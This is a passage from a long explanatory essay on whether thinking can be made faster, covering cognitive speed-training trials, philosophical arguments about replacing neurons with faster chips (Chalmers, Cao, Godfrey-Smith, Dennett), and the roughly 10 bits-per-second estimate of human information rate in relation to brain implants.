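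The driving results are mixed too. People who received speed or reasoning training caused fewer collisions over the next six years. But *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults* points out that they had more collisions that were not their fault, and no fewer collisions overall.

The most striking claim for speed training concerns dementia. In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed 2,021 of the ACTIVE participants using records from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. A *hazard ratio* compares the rates of new diagnoses in two groups, so a ratio of 0.75 means the rate was 25% lower than in the comparison group.

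| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio compared with no training (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% | 1 |
| All speed-trained | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Speed training with boosters | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed training without boosters | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |
| Reasoning training with boosters | 45.1% | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) |

*Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026), a statement from the NIH, the American health agency that funded the research, emphasizes the 25% reduction. That figure applies only to people assigned boosters, which the researchers offered only to those who had finished at least eight of the ten original sessions. They may already have been healthier or more determined than the untrained group. A fairer comparison is between people randomly chosen for speed boosters and people who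 qualified but weren't chosen. It gives a hazard ratio of 0.81 (interval 0.66 to 1.00), which is on the edge of significance.

The study's advance plan also left out the boosters. Coe and colleagues say this was a mistake and that the boosters were central to the trial's design from the start. One of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the training software. The finding may still be true, and delaying dementia with a few weeks of practice would be valuable, but this is weak evidence that speed in particular was responsible. The estimate for reasoning training with boosters was not very different. The speed sessions also trained people to divide their attention and adjusted the difficulty to each person, which Coe and colleagues think may have mattered. Keeping a brain healthy for longer is also different from making a healthy person more intelligent.

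### Speed games and reasoning games for children

Older people's abilities may be too settled for the benefits of speed training to spread to other abilities. In *Differential effects of reasoning and speed training in children* (2011), Mackey, Hill and colleagues tested speed training on children aged seven to nine at an after-school programme in Oakland, California, where most pupils came from poor families. They randomly assigned the children to play either reasoning games or speed games for an hour a day, two days a week, for eight weeks. The reasoning games included *Rush Hour*, in which a player slides toy cars to free one from a traffic jam. The speed games included the card game *Blink* and the racing game *Mario Kart*.

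Before and after the programme, the children took a reasoning test made up of pattern puzzles and a speed test in which they had two minutes to translate as many digits as possible into symbols. These are the average scores.

| Group | Pattern puzzles solved | Digits translated |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning games (17 children) | 15.7 before, 20.2 after | 36.5 before, 37.8 after |
| Speed games (11 children) | 17.4 before, 19.1 after | 34.3 before, 42.6 after |

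The children who played reasoning games gained about 10 IQ points on the puzzles but hardly improved on the speed test. Those who played speed games became much faster (an effect size of 1.15) but gained only 3.5 points on the puzzles, which was not statistically significant. This seems at first to match the ACTIVE result, where speed and reasoning improved separately.

With a correlation of 0.3, the causal theory predicts that a speed gain of 1.15 standard deviations should add about 5 points. The observed gain of 3.5 points is closer to 5 than to 0, but with only 11 children it is compatible with either. Mackey and colleagues had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from taking the test a second time. They had expected speed training to help reasoning slightly, by way of working memory. The children who played speed games did recall slightly longer lists of digits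 in reverse order afterwards, but this gain was not significant either.

The children in the reasoning group got better at the puzzles without getting noticeably faster at translating digits. If this larger gain holds up in a bigger sample, the games probably improved something other than general processing speed. They may have taught the children to keep several rules in mind at once, or simply how to approach puzzles of that kind.

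### Why better solvers can take longer

So far, being faster has meant finishing an easy task sooner, but on hard problems more intelligent people can take longer. The young adults whom Schirner and colleagues studied had also taken an untimed test of 24 pattern puzzles, arranged from easy to hard. Those who solved more puzzles tended to take longer over their correct answers (a correlation of 0.72).

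This could be partly because the test ends after five wrong answers in a row, so only good solvers reach the hard puzzles that take longest. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people's times on each puzzle separately. People with higher intelligence scores gave correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles but more slowly on the other sixteen.

Guessing may explain some of what remains. Weak solvers who get a hard multiple-choice puzzle right have often made a lucky guess, which takes little time, while good solvers are more likely to have worked out the answer. Quick guesses would then make up more of the weak solvers' correct answers on hard puzzles, even if both groups' brains worked the same way.

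The more intelligent people were faster on the simple speed tests, so in either case the result doesn't mean that they have slow brains. The time people spent on the puzzles barely correlated with their scores on those tests (0.03 and −0.04). A chess player who thinks for ten minutes may take each mental step as quickly as one who moves after ten seconds, but take many more steps.

Schirner and colleagues propose a mechanism for the slower answers. A hard puzzle consists of smaller problems, and a person has to hold the results of some in working memory while solving others. Someone who settles the main question before having those results is jumping to a conclusion. The researchers suggest that some brains are better at waiting for the results because of how their regions influence one another.

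To explore this, they built computer models of the brains of 650 participants. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to scans of that person's brain. They adjusted the balance of excitation and inhibition between regions until the regions' activity rose and fell together in the same way as in the person's brain. Then they connected the models to a small decision circuit, with one part representing the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain and another the parietal cortex further back.

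In the decision circuit, two groups of neurons compete, one for each possible answer. Each group excites itself and inhibits the other, and the first group whose firing rate reaches a threshold determines the answer. When input from the rest of the brain is strong and poorly synchronised, the circuit's parietal part tends to settle on an answer quickly, before the prefrontal part has contributed much. When the input is weaker and better synchronised, neither group can reach the threshold until activity has built up slowly in the prefrontal part and strengthened the parietal signal. The decision then takes longer and is more often right. Weaker, better synchronised input also makes working memory harder to disrupt, which helps with long problems but is a disadvantage when its contents have to be replaced quickly.

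When Schirner and colleagues ran the circuit inside the personal models, the models of better puzzle solvers tended to decide more slowly and more accurately. But they tried 90 combinations of prefrontal and parietal regions, and puzzle scores correlated significantly with decision time in 57 of them and with accuracy in only 19. In the participants' own scans, the average strength of the connections between regions had a correlation of only 0.13 with the time participants took over puzzles, and a negligible correlation with general intelligence. Schirner and colleagues also acknowledge that many other mechanisms might fit the same data.

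But the trade-off doesn't depend on the details of their model. Suppose a person has to choose between two answers, and a piece of evidence arrives every tenth of a second. Each piece independently has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. A decision circuit collects evidence for 2.5 seconds and then picks the answer that most pieces point to. The table shows what happens when different parts of this system run five times as fast.

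| What runs five times as fast | Time to decide | Pieces of evidence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 s | 25 | 85% |
| Only the decision circuit | 0.5 s | 5 | 68% |
| Only the supply of evidence | 2.5 s | 125 | 99% |
| Both | 0.5 s | 25 | 85% |

Speeding up the decision circuit alone makes the person quicker but less accurate, much as the Copenhagen researcher found with nicotine, while speeding up the supply of evidence alone makes the person more accurate but no quicker. The person makes the same decisions in a fifth of the time only when both speed up together. A reaction-time test with easy questions can't distinguish a faster supply of evidence from a hastier decision, because a little evidence is enough to answer an easy question.

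## Replacing neurons with faster artificial ones

Nicotine and practice can make people respond faster, but they can't speed up a chosen set of neurons and leave the rest alone. Philosophers have imagined a more precise method, in which a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described this in 1980 and thought the person would probably go on talking as before. Chalmers later based the best-known argument for substrate independence on it. His artificial parts run at the same speed as the neurons they replace, but electronic parts could be much faster, so we can use the same thought experiment to work out what would happen if a mind's parts sped up one by one.

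### What the parts have to copy

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defines a functional organisation by a system's components, the states each can be in, and the rules that connect them. These rules specify how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on those states. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is able or inclined to do. For a brain, he thinks a description at the level of single neurons is probably enough.

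Two systems are *functional isomorphs* if they share an organisation at this level of detail and are in corresponding states. Chalmers's *principle of organisational invariance* is that any isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience.

This definition mentions earlier and later states, but not how long they last. In the made-up circuit of axons and relays, the receiving cell kept firing when everything ran twice as fast, but stopped when only the axons did. So an isomorph has to preserve the relative timing of the parts, but arguably not their overall speed. Chalmers writes of isomorphs that are much faster or slower than the original.

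Other definitions are stricter or less clear. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) requires isomorphs to be in corresponding states at corresponding times, which could mean the same clock times or matching points on a compressed timetable. *Is the mind a program?*, a blog post critical of the idea that minds are computations, defines a practical version of that idea in which a simulated brain runs at the same speed as the real world. Someone could accept that version without having an opinion about sped-up minds.

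### Fading qualia

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a headache, *qualia*. Chalmers's fading qualia argument is meant to show that an isomorph made of silicon would have them.

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person has no experience at all.
2. A long series of small replacements leads from the person to the isomorph, and every system in the series has the same functional organisation.
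3. Somewhere in the series, experience either vanishes at a single replacement or fades over many.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish at a single replacement, because the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps and any particular place for one would be arbitrary.
5. If it fades, then somebody partway along has only faint experiences but sincerely reports vivid ones, although he is rational and his mind is working normally.
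6. It is very unlikely that such a person could be so wrong about his own experience.
7. So the silicon isomorph probably is conscious.

Chalmers imagines a man at a basketball game watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Joe, who is halfway through the series, sees only a tepid pink and hears the crowd as a distant rumble. Joe still exclaims about the bright colours and may complain about the noise.

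The philosopher John Searle suggested that such a patient might think "I'm going totally blind" while his own voice, out of his control, told the doctors that he saw a red object. Chalmers answers that there is nowhere in the patient's head for this thought to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. This is a good answer, but it depends on the chips copying the neurons' behavior exactly.

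Critics have attacked both halves of the dilemma. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, warn against assuming that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. Cooling a canary's HVC by a couple of extra degrees, for example, broke its long syllables into short ones. Chalmers had already replied to this sort of case that even when a small change has a large effect, the dependence is continuous, so there are intermediate cases, which raise the problem of fading again. The canary also differs from Joe in that its behaviour changed along with the pattern of activity.

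According to Mogensen, Ned Block denies that Joe's mind is working normally, because he thinks Joe's introspection is plainly malfunctioning. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because Joe's organisation matches a healthy person's, but this assumes that only organisation matters, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Mogensen agrees that the argument has a gap, though he wouldn't be surprised if somebody found a way to close it.

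Mogensen's own reply is that experience need neither vanish suddenly nor fade. If a vivid experience is a particular pattern of activity across a brain, and only neural tissue can make up a brain, then replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that the thing having it is a brain. There is then no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none at all, just as there may be no fact about whether a medium-sized pile of sand is a heap. Neither possibility involves a dim experience. This avoids the dilemma, but it makes whether Joe's headache hurts depend partly on what counts as a brain.

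Carrying out the operation would not settle the matter, because Joe's organisation determines what he says, and he would say that everything looked normal whether or not it did. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, expects people to stop doubting once their friends and relatives have gone through partial replacement and behave normally. He is probably right about what people would believe, but their friends and relatives would behave the same way if the critics were correct.

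### Dancing qualia

A silicon system with the same functional organization as a person's brain might be conscious but have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the person saw red. Chalmers uses his dancing qualia argument to argue against this possibility.

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph sees blue where a person sees red.
2. Divide the series between them into ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to connect them, so some stage must make a noticeable difference to experience while replacing only a tenth of the brain.
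3. Give the person at the start of that stage the silicon circuit from the end of it as a backup, with a switch between the backup and the matching neurons.
4. Flipping the switch changes what the person sees.
5. But the two circuits do the same job, so the person's organisation carries on as before. She can't notice any change, however closely she pays attention and however often somebody flips the switch.
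6. It is extremely unlikely that anyone could fail to notice such a change in her own experience.
7. So the isomorph probably sees red.

Chalmers at first thought this was the stronger of his two arguments, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the one about fading. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, gives a reason to doubt the argument about switching. If the signals that reach the front of the brain are exactly the same before and after the switch, it does not seem absurd that introspection could miss a real difference in experience. People trust introspection to detect changes in experience because those changes ordinarily come with changes in the brain's signals, but the switch is designed to leave the signals unchanged.

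### A part that doesn't wait

Both arguments require each new part to give the same response as the old one, with the same timing. Suppose a neuron takes 10 ms to respond to its inputs and a chip can compute the same response in 0.01 ms. An engineer could make the chip delay its output for the remaining 9.99 ms. The neighbouring cells would then receive their signals at the usual time, so the organisation would stay the same. If Chalmers is right, the mind would also stay the same, but the person would think no faster than before.

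One chip could use the spare time to do the work of up to a thousand such neurons in turn, if it could also store all their states. Chalmers allows something similar when he imagines tiny people replacing the neurons and gradually taking over one another's tasks, until one person does all the work from written records. Combining the work in this way would reduce the number of parts without making any thought faster.

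The other choice is to let the chip send its output at once. Then its neighbours receive a signal almost 10 ms early, and that signal may be wrong, because a real neuron can still respond to other inputs during those 10 ms. If an inhibitory signal arrives after 4 ms, it may stop the neuron from firing, but the chip has already fired. Similarly, if a decision circuit runs five times as fast but its evidence arrives at the usual rate, it has to decide with a fifth of the evidence.

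A person with such a chip no longer has the original organisation, so substrate independence does not guarantee that her mind is unchanged. Chalmers makes the same point about another of Searle's suggestions, that silicon implants might slowly paralyse a person. If they did, they would not have duplicated the organisation, and his principle would not apply.

The fast chip would not necessarily do harm. If its signal normally arrives well before anything else needs it, sending it earlier may make no difference. The crab's stomach rhythm survived large mismatches among the processes in a single cell, but the rats with a warmed striatum misjudged intervals. A person might also adapt to a fast chip over time, since living neurons adjust to the signals they get. But she would have to find out by trying, and her mind could end up organised differently while still working well.

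Replacing a whole region lets the chips use a little more of their speed. They can run ahead of the living brain as long as no signal from outside the region would affect them, then hold their results until the rest of the brain catches up. If such signals arrive every 5 ms, the chips can never usefully run more than 5 ms ahead. Brain regions exchange signals constantly, so most of the extra speed would be wasted.

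Even if signals that arrived early caused no trouble, most of the gain in speed would come when the last neurons were replaced. For example, a thought might travel once round a loop of 20 neurons that each take 10 ms, while a chip takes 0.01 ms and never waits. Replacing 19 of the neurons would make the thought about 20 times faster, and replacing all 20 would make it 1,000 times faster.

| Neurons replaced | Time round the loop | Speed-up |
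|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 ms | 1 |
| 10 | 100.1 ms | 2 |
| 19 | 10.2 ms | 20 |
| 20 | 0.2 ms | 1,000 |

When only one living neuron remains, it accounts for 98% of the total time. Because of Amdahl's law, someone who gradually replaced her neurons to think faster would run all the risks of mismatched timing for years before she got much benefit.

### Shortening every wait together

The engineer can avoid both the risk and the wasted speed by giving every chip an adjustable delay. She keeps each chip matched to the neurons until she has replaced the last living part, then shortens all the delays together. The system is now an emulation like any other, and multiplying every rate by the same factor leaves its sequence of states unchanged, as long as its inputs speed up as well. Those rates include the speed of whatever carries signals between the neurons, so if a chemical normally drifts through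 the tissue, something has to imitate that drift at the higher speed.

Chalmers came close to this point in 1995, when he conceded that nobody could swap a circuit from a much faster isomorph into a person's head "and expect everything to function normally". He suggested running the experiment on a slowed-down version of the isomorph instead. This would show that the slow silicon system sees what the person sees, but not whether a change of speed alone could turn an experience of red into one of blue. He thought it would be "quite arbitrary" if speed could do this when nothing else could.

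That reason is weaker than the one he gives for the rest of the argument, but the fading argument can help because it doesn't require connecting fast parts to slow ones. It can be applied to a series of complete silicon systems, each slightly faster than the last and each in surroundings that run at its own speed. They all go through the same states and give the same reports. If experience faded as the speed rose, some system in the series would be rational and yet badly wrong about how vivid its experience was, exactly as Joe is. So anyone who accepts the argument about Joe has the same reason to think that a faster copy would be conscious. This doesn't settle whether time would feel different to the copy.

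### How much one neuron does

Chalmers's arguments concern what would be true of an exact copy. They don't show that anyone could make one, and several critics doubt that anyone could. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that philosophers oversimplify neurons by treating them as devices that add up their inputs and either fire or don't. Real neurons also respond to nitric oxide and other substances that diffuse through the tissue, and they use adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that supplies cells with energy, as a signal. *Astrocytes*, which philosophers tend to dismiss as support cells, help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as the startle response. Sometimes the unit that matters may be a single branch of a neuron rather than the whole cell.

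A neuron's activity also changes how it will respond next time. Cao therefore counts these internal changes among the outputs that a replacement must reproduce. The more jobs one piece of tissue does at once, the fewer other materials can do them all. The replacement must also work at the right speed, because a mental process often has to stay synchronized with other processes or with the outside world.

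Cao denies only that anyone could build the copy. She says her argument is compatible with organisational invariance, so she can agree that an exact silicon copy would have the same mind while doubting that the laws of nature allow one. She is also agnostic, or even optimistic, about machines that reproduce a single narrow ability.

Her point about the computing needed for simulation applies particularly to gradual replacement. Simulating how two proteins interact for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. If a chip had to work at that level of detail, it would be far slower than the neuron it replaced. A chip that is too fast can delay its signals to match the living neurons around it, but one that is too slow can't keep up with them. Block similarly worried that some of the ways neurons affect one another might be impossible "to simulate in real time in a small space",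 though he set this aside for the sake of argument. A complete emulation avoids the problem because all its parts can run slowly together.

Functionalists reply that a chip doesn't have to track every molecule. Chalmers, like Sandberg and Bostrom, has argued that a copy is good enough if its errors stay within the brain's own noise. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) answers that this works for a single response but not over a lifetime, because neurons keep changing as they operate and small differences build up.

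How much the errors build up depends on whether they are random or consistently biased. Suppose a synapse undergoes 10,000 small adjustments and a chip gets each one wrong by 1%. If the errors are random and independent, they will typically add up to about one adjustment. If every error makes the synapse slightly too strong, they will add up to 100 adjustments. Random errors are therefore much like the brain's own noise, while a consistent bias could slowly turn the copy into a different person. Engineers could look for such a bias by testing chips against real neurons, but the tests would have to run for a long time.

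In reply to critics who thought the brain too complex to emulate, Chalmers estimated that simulating individual cells well would take until the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the detail that intelligent behaviour needs, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admits these are guesses, and they concern intelligent behaviour, which may need much less detail than a perfect copy of a particular person.

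### Living cells and brain rhythms

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith goes further than Cao and also doubts that a computer copy would be conscious. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith (2016) points out that a cell's chemistry happens in what one biophysicist calls a molecular storm, in which water molecules hit each large molecule trillions of times a second. A cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. It uses the same chemistry to process information and keep itself alive, and he argues that a machine without a metabolism can share only the broad outline of what a cell does.

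Godfrey-Smith claims that silicon would do something different from what neurons do, not that it could do everything they do and still fail to count because it is silicon. As chips replaced neurons, the person's behaviour would change too, at first by milliseconds and then by more. Joe would not be an exact isomorph, so nobody would have to explain how he could be wrong about everything while working normally. Godfrey-Smith even thinks there is no proper answer to how accurate the timing of a "perfect" duplicate must be, because one system can only be more or less similar to another.

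This weakens the fading argument as a proof, but may not matter much in practice. The timing of a person's brain activity also varies by milliseconds from one day to the next, and nobody thinks this endangers her experience. To show that Joe's experience has faded, a critic has to name a difference that matters to experience and that chips can't reproduce.

Godfrey-Smith's candidate is the slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of a brain. They arise partly from ions moving across cell membranes without triggering spikes, and they influence when neurons fire. In one experiment he describes, flies saw two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object. When the researchers made the smaller one more attractive by activating a reward circuit, the fly's rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second synchronised with the smaller object's flicker. This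 shows only that the rhythm is correlated with attention. *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) also mentions better evidence from experiments in which people did better at memory tasks when a device on the scalp made one of their slow rhythms more synchronised.

If Godfrey-Smith is right, a chip that sent the correct spikes would still be an incomplete replacement, because it would contribute nothing to the rhythm around it. A functionalist can reply that the rhythm should be copied too. But Godfrey-Smith thinks that a computer program would only represent the rhythm, and that a conscious machine would need hardware in which something physically oscillated. In Chalmers's terms, they disagree about whether consciousness is like a rainstorm, which isn't wet when simulated, or like a computer, which is still a computer when simulated.

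Godfrey-Smith accepts that a machine could really perceive, learn and decide, in a broad sense of these words, so he doesn't deny that a computer copy would think. He suspects that biology matters more to feeling than to intelligence, but he allows that a conscious machine might be made with new hardware. Such a machine might still run faster than a brain. At ten times the speed, a rhythm of 25 cycles per second would rise to 250. If the rhythm's role is to make neurons fire together, it could do that equally well at the higher rate.

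Other philosophers are not persuaded. Rosenberg (2018) argues in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that Godfrey-Smith's appeal to metabolism fails to explain experience. Block has asked why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on experience if brain rhythms matter so much to it. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but doesn't answer it.

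Block suggests that consciousness may depend on the way nervous systems constantly convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. He too mainly doubts that a copy would be conscious, not that it would think. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post on a recent paper of his, gives the functionalist reply that people who think biology is crucial should say which mechanisms technology can't provide. If Block is right and a conscious mind needs real chemical signals, it could run only as fast as the chemistry allowed, however fast its electronics were.

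The neuroscientist Anil Seth also separates consciousness from intelligence. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism. On that view, a fast copy of a brain might solve every problem the original could, and sooner, without feeling anything. Functionalists reply that being alive may matter only because of what it enables a brain to do, in which case a copy that did the same things would also be conscious.

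### The energy a fast copy would need

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, raises a different objection, based on the energy that thinking uses. He argues that real information processing depends on energy and energy depends on material substrates, so information processing depends on its substrate and substrate independence is false. He admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive, and claims only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases.

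As sketched, the argument shows only that a mind needs some material that can supply energy. Functionalists never denied that. They deny that it has to be one particular material. Thagard's evidence better supports the practical conclusion that a material may waste too much energy to support a mind. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and he thinks our ancestors could support such a large brain only because cooking gave them more energy from their food. He doesn't deny that machines could think, and writes that engineers might achieve full artificial intelligence by methods that ignore how human minds work.

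Energy matters if a copy is to run fast. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts. A copy that was just as efficient and a thousand times as fast would use the same energy per thought, but it would need 20 kilowatts of power. Removing that much heat from something the size of a brain would be hard. Existing chips are less efficient than the brain. IBM's TrueNorth, which Thagard mentions, has a million simple artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. Matching the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 86,000 such chips and about 6 kilowatts, even at ordinary speed and without counting the connections between them.

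Heat would be a particular problem during gradual replacement, because chips that warmed the surrounding tissue would speed up some processes in neighbouring neurons more than others.

### Dennett's "Fast Thinking"

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, asks whether a copy that ran at the wrong speed could have a mind, whereas most of these critics ask about a copy made of the wrong material. He was answering Searle, who held that no computer program could produce a mind just by running. Dennett thought the right program could, but he suggested, without being sure, that no electronic computer could run it fast enough to control "the swift, intelligent, intentional activity" of a normal human being.

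Dennett begins with an objection somebody had made, that no creature in a two-dimensional world could be intelligent because the wires in a flat brain can't cross. He replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. The flat brain could then compute whatever a solid one can, but more slowly, and a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense. But if everything that mattered in its world happened a hundred times more slowly, a brain a hundred times slower would work just as well.

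If neurons used the molecules inside them to compute, a chip might never keep up, because it would be larger and slower than the molecules it had to imitate. Dennett reports the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás's objection that signals from single molecules would spread too slowly through a cell for it to benefit from their speed. Dennett calls this line of argument inconclusive at best. He also cites an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, about 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the time. The Shenzhen machine has a peak speed 2,700 times that estimate, so computers no longer lack the raw speed he worried about, unless neurons do compute with their molecules.

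Dennett's most useful example is a pair of machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower than the other and made of beer cans and string. In one sense they have the same abilities, since they compute the same function. But only the fast one can guide a body through the real world, and Dennett says that we might therefore call it a mind but not the slow one. He thinks speed matters relative to the world, so slowing down the world would do just as well, and he denies that speed has some mysterious effect above a threshold.

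This seems to conflict with the view that a slowed or sped-up mind is still the same mind. Suppose the slow machine is an emulation of a person. A thought that took her ten seconds takes the emulation 116 days. In surroundings slowed by the same factor, it does and says everything she would, and Dennett's own reasoning implies that it is as intelligent there as she is here. But if it controlled a robot body in ordinary surroundings, it would fall over before it noticed that it was losing its balance.

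But connecting the body doesn't change the program. Suppose an operator slows an emulation, along with the simulated room it is in, by a factor of a million for a week, then restores its normal speed. By its own reckoning, about six-tenths of a second have passed. Its memories and thoughts carry on without a break, so it would be very odd to say that its mind stopped existing for a week and then came back. It makes more sense to say that it could not have coped with the ordinary world during that week. Dennett's argument is convincing about the practical intelligence needed to cope with the world, but less convincing about whether the emulation has a mind.

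Slow and fast minds also fare differently on his test. A fast mind can delay its answer until the right moment, as a chip can wait for its neighbours, but a slow mind can't hurry when a situation requires a quick response. So Dennett gives no reason to think that a whole mind would lose any ability by being sped up, provided that it can tolerate waiting.

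## A faster channel into and out of the brain

An implant can change the connection between the brain and the outside world without changing the neurons themselves. In a *brain-computer interface*, electrodes record signals from the brain, and a computer translates them into text, speech or movement. Some interfaces also send signals into the brain. Most recipients are paralysed, but Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes such implants, wants healthy people to use them too. He argues that healthy people have "a bandwidth problem", because communicating through their fingers is too slow, and that a faster link would let them live in symbiosis with AI.

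Musk's plan to bypass the fingers with an implant assumes that people form thoughts much faster than they can type them. If people think of what to type only about as fast as they can type it, the implant would save very little time.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, compared the speeds of very different activities by measuring each in bits per second. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, so it carries 3 bits. When some options are likelier than others, the average information in a choice is

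H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each option and the sum covers all of them. A choice between two equally likely options carries 1 bit, but if one of them has a 90% chance, the choice carries only 0.47 bits.

A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so she types at about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard she hits each key, because it makes no difference to the text.

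Perhaps people think faster than their hands can move. To check, "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" examines tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A recent record took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of studying the cube. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so the competitor took in about 65 bits in that time. That is 11.8 bits per second. Cubers tend to spend about as long looking as turning. If hand speed were the main limit, turning should take much longer than looking.

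The table gives some of the other rates that Zheng and Meister collected.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
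| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The information rate of speech depends on whether one counts sounds or words. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for the sounds and about 13 for the words.

The senses gather roughly 100 million times as much information as a person's behaviour expresses. One of the eye's cone cells can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million of them, so together they can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Most of this never reaches the brain, because the optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a person's behaviour expresses.

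Zheng and Meister conclude that the limit lies between the senses and the muscles. The brain already receives far more information than it can use, so a wider channel in would add to the excess, and a wider channel out would have little more to carry. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador agrees, telling Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

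This is a good argument against a thousandfold speed-up, but the estimates are too rough to rule out a smaller one. The rates in the table differ by a factor of ten, which hardly matters for explaining a gap of 100 million but matters a lot for deciding whether to have an implant. People read three or four times as fast as a skilled typist types, so the typist's output might be able to increase somewhat. Someone who types 30 words a minute could go four times faster by matching the skilled typist, though he could get most of that gain by dictating.

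Nearly all the evidence also comes from tasks that people perform with their bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that this leaves open whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the brain. To estimate the rate of thought alone, Zheng and Meister use the game Twenty Questions. If twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify what a player has thought of, she chose among about a million things in a few seconds, which is 10 bits per second or less. But this counts only the thing she settled on, not any others she may have considered and rejected first.

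### What the figure leaves out

The best-known objection concerns movement. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply to it in 2025.

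Matt Angle of the brain-implant company Paradromics estimated how much information it takes to describe the body's posture as it moves. If 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and move ten times a second, the total is 14 × log₂ 10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. Treating the joints as independent, which they seldom are, raises the estimate, but using such coarse positions lowers it. Angle accepts that more sensory input is unlikely to speed up thought, although his company sells high-bandwidth implants.

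Zheng and Meister deliberately leave this activity out because they count only differences that matter to a task. When someone turns one face of a Rubik's cube, her brain, spinal cord and muscles constantly adjust her grip, but she has made only one choice. So the objection changes the estimate of how much the nervous system does, but it doesn't show that anyone could make choices faster.

It does affect what an interface might be good for. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could control a robotic suit with a few spoken commands and have the machine compute the movements. That might be enough for fetching a drink. But nobody can describe a stumble quickly enough to stop a fall, so either the suit must balance by itself or the interface must carry much more than 10 bits per second.

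A faster channel could also speed up reflexes more than decisions. At 75 metres per second, a signal takes about 13 ms to travel along a metre of nerve, or 27 ms there and back. Removing that delay would make a reflex that takes 50 ms more than twice as fast, but a considered choice that takes 350 ms only 1.08 times as fast.

Even the reflex would be limited by the speed of the muscles. Jiang describes a proposal by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki that muscles help to set the pace of the brain. Muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals, so commands to the muscles need similar timing whatever the size of the brain. Mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet many of their rhythms have similar frequencies. Signals have further to travel in a large brain, but a small number of thick, fast axons may make up for the distance. If this is right, evolution has sped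 up some of the brain's wiring to keep its timing the same, not to make the animal think faster.

Others dispute that the rate is fixed. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) argue that earlier researchers found a constant rate because they used simple choices between a few options. Lam and Zénon measured the information people used to correct their errors while tracking something with their eyes and hands, and found that this rate rose as the task got harder. So people may work below their limit on easy tasks, and a slow rate on one task doesn't prove that they can't go faster. But this doesn't show that the limit is high, or that an implant would raise it.

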